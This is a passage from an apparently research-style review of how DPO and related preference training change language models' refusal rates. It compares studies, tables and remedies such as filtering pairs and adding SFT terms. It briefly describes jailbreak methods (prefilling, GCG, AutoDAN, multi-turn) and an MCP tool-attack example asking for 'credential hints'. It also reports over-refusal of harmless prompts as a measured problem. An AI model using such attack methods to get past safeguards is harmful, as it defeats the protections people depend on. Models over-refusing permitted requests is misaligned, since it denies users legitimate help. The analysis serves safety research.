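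They compared these pairs with the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, using 10,000 prompts and three models with no explicit safety training. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer right after DPO and after further SFT on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original pairs, after DPO | Selected own answers, after DPO | Original pairs, after further SFT | Selected own answers, after further SFT |
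|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

The selected answers helped two of the models right after DPO and made no real difference to Mistral. After further SFT, they reduced the harmful rate by two to four points for all three models. That reduction is small compared with the increase from the SFT itself, which raised the rate by at least 18 points in every case.

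The Alpaca result also suggests that natural wording was not the only benefit. The dataset's original pairs were generated by an Alpaca-7B model, so they should already have been fairly natural for the Alpaca-7B model tested. The eight-point improvement more likely came from picking the best and worst of 50 answers. This is consistent with the Razin account, in which a clear difference between the two responses matters more than their source. But none of the three models had been trained to refuse, so the experiment could not show whether either set of pairs would weaken existing refusals.

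### Getting contrasting pairs from a cautious model

Taken together, these studies favour pairs that contrast in content but come from a similar source. For a model that already refuses most unsafe requests, such pairs are hard to obtain. One option is to sample more answers. With $n$ independent answers to a prompt, the probability of getting at least one refusal and one compliant answer is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

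| Refusal probability | 2 answers | 4 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% |

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each safety prompt and pairing the safest with the least safe, as scored by another model. Four answers are more likely than two to include both a refusal and a compliant answer, but if the model refuses 99% of the time, they will usually all be refusals. The team also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to prevent the model from learning a preference for length. This is sensible, but it could remove many of the pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, since refusals are often much shorter.

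When none of the 50 answers to a prompt was unsafe, Zhang and colleagues used a less helpful safe answer as the rejected response. For a cautious model, this would often create the kind of same-type pair that weakened refusals in the Razin experiment. Leaving out these prompts would be safer, but the training data would then lack the requests that the model refuses most reliably.

Developers can also prompt the model to produce the missing response. Li and colleagues used a system prompt to obtain refusals from a model that might otherwise have complied. With a cautious model, developers would instead need to prompt for a compliant answer to use as the rejected response. That answer would still be in roughly the model's own style, though the model might rarely give it without the prompt.

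A third approach is to pair answers from two versions of a model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) took the chosen responses from an improved, safer version and the rejected ones from the original. This runs the risk identified in *More is Less*, because the source of each response reveals its label. DPO alone made the model safer but made its text worse. When the researchers first used SFT to train the model to imitate the safer version, its output was both safe and fluent. This SFT step would have made the chosen responses more likely under the model before DPO began.

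## What prevented the loss in tests

Besides replacing the responses with gold pairs, Razin and colleagues tried two remedies on the original data, discarding most of the pairs and adding an SFT term to the loss. Both stopped the drop in refusal rates, and discarding pairs raised them further. However, the filtered runs involved much less training, and the researchers did not check whether any model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

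### Keeping the least similar pairs

For the filtered runs, the researchers ranked each model's training pairs by length-normalized CHES score and kept the 5% with the lowest scores, which are the pairs whose two responses the model represents most differently. They then ran DPO on these pairs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the same rate at which training on the full dataset had caused the drop. A lower learning rate therefore cannot explain this result, though it might explain part of the good result with gold pairs.

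Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. Keeping more lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had.

The 15% limit is close to the estimated share of contrasting pairs, which was at most roughly 9% to 16% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 21% for Gemma-2B-IT. Contrasting pairs tend to have low scores, so a strict filter probably keeps mostly those. A looser filter keeps more pairs than there are contrasting ones, so it also includes pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers.

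If that is why filtering worked, the simpler rule of keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer might work equally well. The SORRY-Bench judge had already labelled every response, so the researchers could have tested this rule, but they report no such run. It is therefore unclear whether the CHES score adds anything to the labels in this setting. The score would be more useful for preference data in which no label separates good responses from bad ones as clearly.

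### One update instead of twelve

Five percent of about 370 pairs is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. The paper doesn't state how many updates the filtered runs had, but it describes training for one epoch, which would mean a single update with 5% of the pairs and at most two with 15%, or about 55 pairs. The full dataset gave about twelve updates.

A single update could still have changed the model considerably, because RMSProp starts with unusually large steps. With PyTorch's default settings, no warm-up and gradients of constant size, the first update would move the parameters 18% as far as all twelve updates together if they all pointed in the same direction. If their directions were unrelated, the updates would partly cancel out, and the first would move the parameters about 56% as far as all twelve.

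Less training may therefore explain why refusals did not decline, but not why they increased, since a model that has barely changed should refuse about as often as before. A short run also doesn't protect a model from bad data. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates dropped after training that, for Llama, probably lasted about three updates.

The tests lack a control run on 18 randomly selected pairs with the same settings. If refusals also held steady or rose in that run, the shorter training would explain much of the result. A run on the 18 pairs with the highest scores would be an even stronger test, since the theory predicts that refusals would fall.

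### Adding an SFT term

The second remedy keeps all the pairs and adds an imitation loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the SFT term. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower the log-probability of both responses without increasing that loss. The SFT term penalizes this because it grows whenever the chosen response becomes less likely.

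Razin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with three runs each, and kept the value that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. This was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

These values are larger than they look. When training begins, the DPO loss pushes the chosen response up with a weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The SFT term adds a push with weight $\lambda$, so it was initially twice as strong as DPO's own upward push for Llama and 20 times as strong for Gemma. Gemma's training was thus closer to ordinary SFT with a small preference component. (This assumes that the SFT term uses the log-probability of the whole response, as in the formula. If the software averages over tokens instead, the term is much weaker.)

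The table shows the effect of the extra push on the two invented pairs from the mathematical account. The SFT term has twice the weight of DPO's upward push, as with Llama. The changes are for one small step of plain gradient descent, in the same units as before.

| Pair | Loss | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar | DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
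| Less similar | DPO with SFT term | +7 | +6 | +1 |
| More similar | DPO | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| More similar | DPO with SFT term | +7.6 | +8.2 | −0.6 |

The SFT term makes the chosen response more likely in both cases, but it also makes the rejected one more likely, because the two responses depend on many of the same parameters. For the more similar pair, the rejected response's likelihood rises more than the chosen one's.

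If both responses are refusals, this side effect is welcome, since the model should give either of them more often. If both comply, the SFT term trains the model to imitate a compliant answer to an unsafe request. By the earlier estimate, both responses complied in between 21% and 26% of Llama's pairs. This may be why the SFT term did less for refusal rates than filtering, which probably removed most of these pairs. Applying the term only when the chosen response is a refusal could test this explanation.

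Filtering did better than the SFT term even though the researchers chose the SFT coefficient that gave the highest refusal rate, which strengthens the case for filtering. But the best coefficient for Gemma was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap. They also kept the learning rate at $5\times10^{-6}$ and report no run that combined the SFT term with filtering.

### The same pattern with IPO

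The researchers repeated the comparison with IPO, which trains towards a fixed target margin, set here at 50 nats. Refusal rates again fell after training on the original pairs, and filtering again mitigated the problem. Although IPO does not reward widening the margin past the target, a model can still reach 50 nats by making both responses much less likely, just as it can with DPO.

This result makes it less likely that the cause is specific to the DPO formula. The test is not fully independent, because the IPO runs used the same prompts, pairs and optimizer, and the learning rates the researchers had chosen for DPO.

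The SFT term needed far larger coefficients with IPO. The researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 because smaller values had no noticeable effect, and the largest value was again the best for both models. At the start of training, IPO pushes the margin up with a weight of 100, so an SFT term with a coefficient of 1,000 is ten times as strong.

### Chosen responses lost probability while refusals rose

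The remedy that best preserved the probability of the chosen responses did not produce the most refusals, which suggests that losing this probability was not the whole problem. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses, in nats.

| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
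| Original pairs with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

By this measure, the SFT term solved the problem, while filtering only reduced it. In Gemma, filtering prevented less than a quarter of the drop in chosen log-probability under DPO. But the filtered models refused more often than those trained with the SFT term. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, since the standard deviation across the three filtered DPO runs was under 3 nats for each model.

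The explanation depends partly on which responses the last row covers. Razin and colleagues describe the figures as averages "over the training sets", which could mean all of the 370 or so pairs or only the 18 that remained after filtering.

If the average covers all the pairs, it includes those in which the chosen response complies because both responses do. A model that learns to refuse more should become less likely to give those answers. In Llama, this alone could account for the whole decline. If the refusals kept their log-probability on average and 21% to 26% of the chosen responses were compliant, each compliant answer would have had to lose between 107 and 132 nats, which is only about 0.3 nats per token for an answer of 400 tokens.

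The same explanation is less convincing for Gemma. By a similar estimate, only about 9% to 20% of its chosen responses complied, so each of those would have had to lose at least 230 nats. With answers limited to 512 tokens, that is at least about 0.45 nats per token. Some of Gemma's chosen refusals probably lost probability as well.

Now suppose the average covers only the 18 pairs that remained. Most of their chosen responses were probably refusals, and training made those exact refusals much less likely. For a 40-token refusal, a loss of 27.7 nats would halve the average token's probability. If the model still refused more often, the lost probability must have gone to refusals with different wording. This would be benign displacement, even though the chosen responses lost more than half as much log-probability as in the runs where refusals declined.

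On either reading, where the lost probability goes matters more than how much the chosen responses lose. The type of pair may affect where it goes. When a pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, DPO directly lowers the probability of the compliant answer. The same parameter changes probably make similar answers less likely too, so other refusals are the most likely to gain. When both responses are refusals, DPO lowers the probability of one of them, and nothing in the pair discourages compliance.

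Separate averages for chosen refusals and chosen compliant answers would help settle which reading is right. A rise in the combined average can also mislead. The SFT term makes every chosen response more likely, including the compliant ones, so some of Llama's gain of 28.6 nats may reflect training that made the model less safe.

### More refusals may not mean a better model

The refusal rate on SORRY-Bench can rise for good or bad reasons. The model may have become better at recognizing unsafe requests, or it may have started refusing everything. It may also have started producing nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal.

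Razin and colleagues report no tests of helpfulness or of refusals on harmless prompts for any of these runs. The sample answers in the paper come from models trained with plain DPO, so they don't show what the filtered models wrote. The researchers say further work should examine whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following.

Over-refusal is a particular concern with the filtered data. A model gives one refusal and one compliant answer to the same request mainly when it is undecided, and it may well be undecided about requests that are only mildly objectionable. Training it to refuse those could lead it to refuse some harmless requests too. However, if the refusal rates cover all the training prompts, the filtered run had not used about 95% of them. The improvement would then show that the model had learned more than how to answer 18 requests, although a model that refused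 everything would show the same improvement.

The researchers could test for this simply by giving the models harmless requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones and counting the refusals before and after training.

### DOG-DPO and the selection of safety pairs by geometry

A later study, *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), did include such a test. It selected safety pairs by how a model represents them and measured both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts. It kept 30,000 of about 259,000 pairs from five public datasets. The goal was to make training more efficient by removing redundant data, not to prevent a loss of refusals.

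For each response, the method averages the model's last-layer hidden states over all tokens. It then subtracts the average for the rejected response, $\bar h^-$, from the average for the chosen one, $\bar h^+$:

$$z=\bar h^+-\bar h^-$$

The resulting vector $z$ is the direction in which the chosen response differs from the rejected one. The method finds the 50 directions that account for most of the variation in the largest dataset, then adds directions for what is distinctive about the other four. It selects pairs one at a time, favouring those whose responses differ strongly along these directions and that do not duplicate pairs already selected.

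This approach is closely related to CHES filtering, though Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two. Apart from a shift of one token position, the length-normalized CHES score can be written in terms of the same vector:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}=\langle\bar h^+,\bar h^-\rangle-\lVert\bar h^+\rVert^2=-\langle\bar h^+,z\rangle$$

If the model represents both responses almost identically, $z$ is close to zero, so the pair's CHES score is near zero rather than strongly negative, and DOG-DPO also ranks the pair low. The methods can rank pairs with a large difference differently. CHES ranks a pair highly only if $z$ points in roughly the same direction as the chosen response's average, whereas DOG-DPO measures the size of the difference along its selected directions. CHES also scores each pair separately, so it could select many near-duplicates.

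The table shows results for two small chat models. The attack figures are averages over four benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The over-refusal figures come from the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, and count each partial refusal as half a refusal.

| Training pairs | Gemma-3-1B, attacks that succeeded | Gemma-3-1B, safe prompts refused | Llama-3.2-3B, attacks that succeeded | Llama-3.2-3B, safe prompts refused |
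|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 21.8% | 25.4% | 12.8% |
| 30,000 at random | 30.8% | 24.4% | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 30,000 selected by DOG-DPO | 22.8% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| All 259,000 | 25.6% | 25.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |

Training on selected pairs reduced successful attacks much more than training on randomly sampled pairs, with no sign of extra over-refusal. Llama's over-refusal rates with random and selected pairs differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one prompt out of 250. Over-refusal rose by about three points, or seven prompts, compared with Llama before training, but this could also be due to chance. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, hardly changed, from 60.7% before training to 60.8% after training on the selected pairs.

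Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the successor to the larger model in the original experiment. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The success rate of AutoDAN attacks fell from 81.7% to 0.2%, and that of WildJailbreak, another set of harmful prompts, fell from 51% to 3.5%. Training on randomly selected pairs lowered the rates to 6.5% and 7%, so most of the improvement came from DPO on this data and only a little from the selection. The model's MMLU score dropped by about one point, as it did with random pairs.

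DOG-DPO is therefore weak evidence for a remedy. Even randomly selected pairs made the models safer by this measure, so there was no loss of safety to prevent. The study also reported successful attacks but not refusal rates for plain unsafe requests. It published curves for the training loss and the margin but not for the log-probability of chosen responses, so displacement may have occurred unnoticed.

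The main runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.1$, the same values as in the experiment where refusals collapsed, and continued for 1,408 updates instead of about twelve. Those two settings are therefore not enough to make a model less safe. The optimizer was different, which could matter, but so was the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the two responses in safety datasets typically differ sharply. This isn't true of all their data, because two of the five sources were PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, where most pairs have two unsafe or two safe responses. But half of the pairs came from an English version of CValues, and most of the examples they print from the pool pair a refusal with a compliant answer.

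Their results also suggest that filtering by strength of contrast alone has limits. When they selected the pairs with the strongest signal and ignored duplication, the success rate of AutoDAN attacks rose from 2.9% to 21.4%, and that of WildJailbreak attacks from 10.5% to 25.5%. A developer who keeps only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores could have the same problem if those pairs all concern similar requests. The original experiment would not have revealed this problem because its 370 prompts, spread over 45 categories, contained little duplication.

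## Other safety training runs: refusals gained, lost or unchanged

Developers often use DPO to teach refusal without measuring likelihood displacement. In six studies from 2025 and 2026 that did this, refusals became more common in some models, declined by less than eight percentage points in others and never appeared in one. None of the six reports a collapse like the one in the Razin experiment, but they mostly used contrasting pairs, which the Razin results suggest are safer.

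### Contrasting pairs on SORRY-Bench prompts

Zhao and colleagues came closest to running a control for the Razin experiment, although they used DPO only as a baseline for their own loss, DOOR. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two Razin models, and Gemma-2-2B-IT, the successor to the other. They used 400 preference pairs, about as many as in the Razin runs, with 180 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions.

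Every pair contrasted a refusal from the original model with a harmful answer from a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned on 110 examples of compliance. They then checked the pairs by hand. This is a practical way to get contrasting pairs from a model that tends to refuse, while keeping both responses fairly close to its own style.

The table compares the models' results before and after DPO. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. GCG adds a computer-optimized string to a harmful request, and multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over several messages.

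| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after DPO | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attacks that succeeded | 54.7% | 21.0% | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 30.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | 19.8% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 52.1% | 52.1% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| XSTest prompts refused | 40.9% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 43.8% |

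No attack became more successful. The GCG and AutoDAN results may overstate the improvement, because the researchers optimized those attacks against the original models, and almost any change to the parameters could make the attacks less effective. The prefilling test doesn't have this problem. The study gives no refusal rates for plain unsafe requests, so its results can't be compared directly with the Razin figures. But a model that had lost more than half of its refusals would be unlikely to resist prefilling so much better than before.

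The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, twice the rate in the Razin safety runs and the value the Razin team had found unstable. Training lasted ten epochs in batches of two, or at least 2,000 updates, compared with about twelve in the Razin runs. A high learning rate is therefore not enough to destroy refusals in these models.

But other differences could have protected the refusals. Zhao and colleagues gave DPO a weight of only 0.2 and put the other 0.8 on imitating helpful answers to 400 ordinary requests. This imitation loss doesn't make refusals more likely, but it limits general damage to the model. They also set $\beta$ to 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the updates shrink much sooner as the margin grows, which leaves displacement less time to build up. At a margin of 20 nats, the factor that scales each DPO update is 0.12 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.00005 with $\beta = 0.5$.

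The study also found that DPO lowered the probability of the training refusals when they followed a harmful opening. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of DPO's weakness, and SFT that taught the models to refuse even after a harmful opening did reduce prefilling success further, to 7.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. But the displacement under DPO was at least partly benign. The DPO models also complied with far fewer prefilling attacks than the original models, so some of the lost probability must have gone to other responses that the judge considered safe.

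### Refusing harmful tool requests

In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) used DPO to teach models to refuse attacks through the Model Context Protocol. These attacks are requests that sound friendly and contain no obviously harmful words. In one, the attacker asks for a quick look at some log files that might contain "useful credential hints".

For every attack in the training data, the chosen response was the same refusal, and the rejected one was the tool commands that would carry out the attack. For harmless requests, the chosen response used the right tool and the rejected one used its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it. Unlike most pairs in the Razin data, none of these pairs had a refusal as the rejected response, so DPO never directly trained the model against refusing.

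Halloran generated ten answers to each test attack and counted the attack as refused only if the model refused all ten times. By this measure, the refusal rate of the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rose from 23.8% to 34%. Across the models, refusal rates rose by an average of 87% in relative terms, and the models still accepted nearly all harmless requests.

The paper's average strict refusal rate after DPO is probably a mistake. It reports that the average across the eight models fell from 8.5% before training to 6.7% after DPO. For an average of 6.7%, the eight rates would have to add up to 53.6%, but the two Llama models with published results alone account for 57.9% (34% for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.9% for Llama-3.2-1B). The evidence points to a modest gain in refusals.

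Some models barely learned to refuse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, trained to reason step by step before answering, strictly refused only about two of the test attacks at first. Its training loss levelled off quickly, and extending training to 90 epochs raised the number to only about four.

### Losses and gains in Arabic

Outside the Razin experiment, the clearest evidence that DPO can reduce refusals comes from a study of Arabic safety training. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five chat models with SFT on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, then with DPO. They counted refusals on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts, all written by people.

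The DPO data had 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts, each with a refusal chosen over a harmful answer, and 10,000 pairs for harmless prompts. The researchers built two versions of the harmless pairs. In one, a helpful answer was chosen over a refusal, and in the other, both answers were helpful. Each table cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

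| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO, help over refusal | After DPO, two helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.1% / 16.3% | 88.0% / 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 86.1% / 17.9% | 85.7% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 89.5% / 13.7% | 90.3% / 14.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 96.2% / 31.3% | 94.5% / 28.3% |

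ALLaM and the two Qwen models refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO. Even small drops matter when few harmful requests get through to begin with. Qwen2.5-3B failed to refuse 7.2% of harmful prompts after SFT and 13.9% after DPO, nearly twice as many. The drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because Zbib and colleagues ran DPO six times on each of these three models, varying the harmless pairs and the order of the training files, and refusals of harmful prompts declined every time.

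For ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B, refusals dropped about as much even when the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers. This suggests that the drop did not come mainly from those pairs teaching the models to prefer helping to refusing. Training on helpful answers might still weaken refusals indirectly, as in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), where DPO on general chat preferences lowered refusal rates by 6.8 and 9.1 percentage points. Running DPO on the harmful prompts alone would show how much the harmless pairs contributed.

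The Qwen models refused less often in general. SFT had made them refuse many more of both harmful and harmless prompts, and DPO partly reversed that change. This explanation fits ALLaM less well, because its refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed with either version of the data. It became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. This would be consistent with displacement away from refusals, but the study doesn't report log-probabilities for the chosen responses.

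Llama-3-8B instead refused more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The same model lost more than half of its refusals in the Razin experiment, but here it had first gone through SFT on refusals. When the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, refusals by a fifth model, Fanar, also rose, from 90.0% to 97.2% of harmful prompts and from 14.0% to 30.1% of harmless ones.

Llama's results also varied between runs. In one run that differed from the others only in the order of the training files, it refused 74.8% of harmless prompts but only 89.3% of harmful ones, which was fewer harmful prompts than it refused before DPO. The software reshuffled the files anyway, so their order may not have been the cause. The results of a single DPO run can evidently be misleading about how a dataset affects a model.

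Some of the responses that replaced refusals may have been harmless. The researchers checked 300 answers by hand, including 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of those 44, 25 were harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or attempts to steer the user towards something safe. The automatic judge disagreed with the final human labels on 11.3% of the answers, so the exact size of each change is uncertain.

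### Manacá: more probable refusals, but none in practice

Manacá is a small Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make it safer with DPO. The most informative was on an earlier version of the model. That attempt used pairs generated by the model itself, each contrasting a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given.

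A first round of 24 updates at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ had almost no effect. The researchers then trained for 153 updates at $10^{-6}$. By the end, the chosen response had become more likely relative to the rejected one in nearly every training pair. The chosen reward, which is $\beta$ times the gain in log-probability, had risen by 0.85, and the scaled margin had reached 1.03. Yet the model refused none of the 16 unsafe prompts that the researchers had held out of training.

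With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 0.85 means the chosen refusals had gained 8.5 nats on average, making them about 5,000 times as likely as before. The rejected answers had lost only about 1.8 nats. Most people expect DPO to have this effect, and by the usual definition there was no likelihood displacement, but the model still complied.

This is possible because a full refusal can become thousands of times more likely and still be very improbable. A gain of 8.5 nats spread evenly over a 50-token refusal is 0.17 nats per token, which raises each token's probability by about 19%. A model that had started a refusal 1% of the time would now do so about 1.2% of the time. The gain might also have gone mostly to later tokens. Training always supplies the earlier tokens of the refusal, so the model can become better at continuing a refusal without becoming more likely to begin one.

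Menezes and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset. They describe the training margin as perfect, but a margin has no upper limit, and only the accuracy was close to its maximum. At a scaled margin of 1.03, the loss was about 0.31 and DPO was still updating the model at about half its initial strength, so more training might have produced some refusals. The test also used only 16 prompts, and a model that refused 15% of unsafe prompts would still refuse none of 16 about 7% of the time.

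The other two attempts used pairs from outside datasets, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers for the newer version of the model. They didn't make the model safer either. Before safety training, the newer version refused roughly 1–3% of 218 unsafe prompts. After SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful and general examples, it refused 97.2%, but it also refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests. The SFT and DPO runs used different data, so this isn't a strict comparison of the two methods, but it shows that the model could learn to refuse and that DPO had failed to teach it to.

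### Two studies that cannot show a change in refusals

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a study of Hausa, reports that the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 100% through DPO, while refusals of harmless prompts fell from 40.5% to 11.0% in the version trained only on human-corrected data. DPO appears to have reduced over-refusal there without making the model less safe.

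The 100% figure is the share of answers that the judge, Google's Gemini, labelled safe rather than unsafe, so incoherent text could count as a refusal. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also scored 100% before any safety training, mainly because it could barely write Hausa.

The sample answers suggest that DPO removed some real refusals. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model refused in good Hausa after SFT on the corrected data. After DPO, it rambled about the shop's history, and the study marks that answer as containing no refusal. Asked about coercing someone into sex, the same model refused after SFT but mostly repeated words from the prompt after DPO.

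On every measure in the study, the DPO models were closer to the original model than to the SFT models they were trained from. They refused 11.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 9.6% for the original, and even answered one harmless question in Chinese, as the original had done. Displacement could explain this if DPO made the fluent refusals learned in SFT much less likely. But the researchers used LoRA, which stored the changes from SFT in added parameters, and the results would look much the same if they had tested the DPO models without those parameters. The log-probabilities of chosen responses during DPO would help distinguish these explanations.

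The study also tested same-type pairs, though with a measure that couldn't detect lost refusals. The researchers added 7,000 pairs to the 3,000 human-corrected ones, and in each added pair both responses were safe and differed only in quality. DPO gave almost the same scores with the extra pairs as without them. But the safety score was already at its maximum and the DPO models' Hausa was already very poor, so these pairs could have done considerable harm without changing the results.

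In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used DPO to train Google's Gemma-4-12B, a newer and larger model than those in the Razin experiment. After training, it refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Their main results don't include refusal rates from before training, so readers can't tell from them whether DPO increased or reduced refusals. Lyu and Rahmani don't draw a conclusion about this because their study is mainly about making preference labels easier to check.

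In 373 of the 465 pairs, a helpful answer was preferred to an unjustified refusal, and in only 90 was a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. If refusals had declined, this imbalance would have been an obvious possible cause.

A second experiment suggests that this training had little effect on how often the model refused toxic prompts. The researchers trained the model on 443 of the same pairs with each of two sets of labels, which differed on the better response in 93 pairs. Refusal rates for harmless prompts differed by five percentage points between the two versions, but those for toxic prompts differed by only 0.2 points. The results were very consistent across five runs for each set. However, the labels may have differed mostly on harmless requests, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence about toxic ones.

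### What the results have in common

The table compares the main results. For Manacá, it shows the run with 153 updates.

| Study | Model | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Prefilling attacks that succeeded | 54.7% | 21.0% | Fell (after a harmful opening) |
| Halloran | Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks refused in all ten answers | 23.8% | 34% | Not given |
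| Zbib and colleagues | ALLaM-7B and two Qwen2.5 models | Harmful prompts refused | 92.3–92.8% | 86.1–89.5% | Not given |
| Zbib and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Harmful prompts refused | 92.8% | 96.2% | Not given |
| Menezes and colleagues | Manacá | Unsafe prompts refused | Not given | 0 of 16 | Rose by 8.5 nats |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful prompts with a safe answer | 100% | 100% | Not given |
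| Lyu and Rahmani | Gemma-4-12B | Toxic prompts refused | Not given | 85.0% | Not given |

In the worst run, one of ALLaM's six, refusals of harmful prompts dropped by less than eight percentage points, compared with 41 for Llama in the Razin experiment. This suggests that DPO is much less likely to sharply reduce refusals when the pairs contrast refusal with compliance. Llama-3-8B is the best example because it became safer in two separate studies that used such pairs.

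The evidence is indirect because none of these studies also trained the same model on same-type pairs with the same settings. Most of the known learning rates were also much lower than the $5\times10^{-6}$ used in the Razin safety runs, which may have prevented larger losses of refusals. The Arabic and Gemma-4 studies used $5\times10^{-7}$, and the Manacá run used $10^{-6}$. Li and colleagues at Bilibili also used $10^{-6}$, training on more than 100,000 pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1. Only Zhao and colleagues used a higher rate, so their result is the strongest evidence that the type of pair matters, but their larger $\beta$ and imitation loss could also have helped.

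Contrasting pairs don't guarantee that DPO will preserve or strengthen refusals. The three Arabic runs that lost refusals each included 10,000 such pairs, and the Manacá run used only such pairs. These studies also can't show how common such failures are, since researchers are probably less likely to publish a safety method that didn't work.

Only two of the studies measured whether the chosen refusals became more likely, and in both the change in probability was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Manacá's refusals became more likely, but the model never refused in the test. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, refusals after a harmful opening became less likely, but the models resisted prefilling attacks better.

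## Refusals lost to general preference data

Preference training can also weaken refusals when it is meant to make a model more helpful. In a July 2026 experiment at the Swiss institutes EPFL and Idiap, DPO on general preferences lowered one small model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 32.2 percentage points. The rate fell by 24.0 points in a second model, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of its pretraining. Refusal rates also fell in the Razin experiment, where the training was meant to teach refusal, but the cause may be different.

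### DPO on UltraFeedback

The experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects how a model responds to later training. The researchers started from an early version of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, with a different source for each copy. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The other four got differently filtered web text, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, or writing about values and how AI should behave.

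All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.1, as in the Razin safety runs, and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, one-tenth of the rate in those runs.

After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety-text model 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points refusal rates then fell during DPO. The last column is for a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token version to SFT.

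| Harmful prompts from | Safety text | Web text | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 8.4 | 11.7 | 21.6 |
| BeaverTails | 27.8 | 33.0 | 36.7 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts only) | 35.7 | 51.9 | 55.0 |
| Average | 24.0 | 32.2 | 37.8 |

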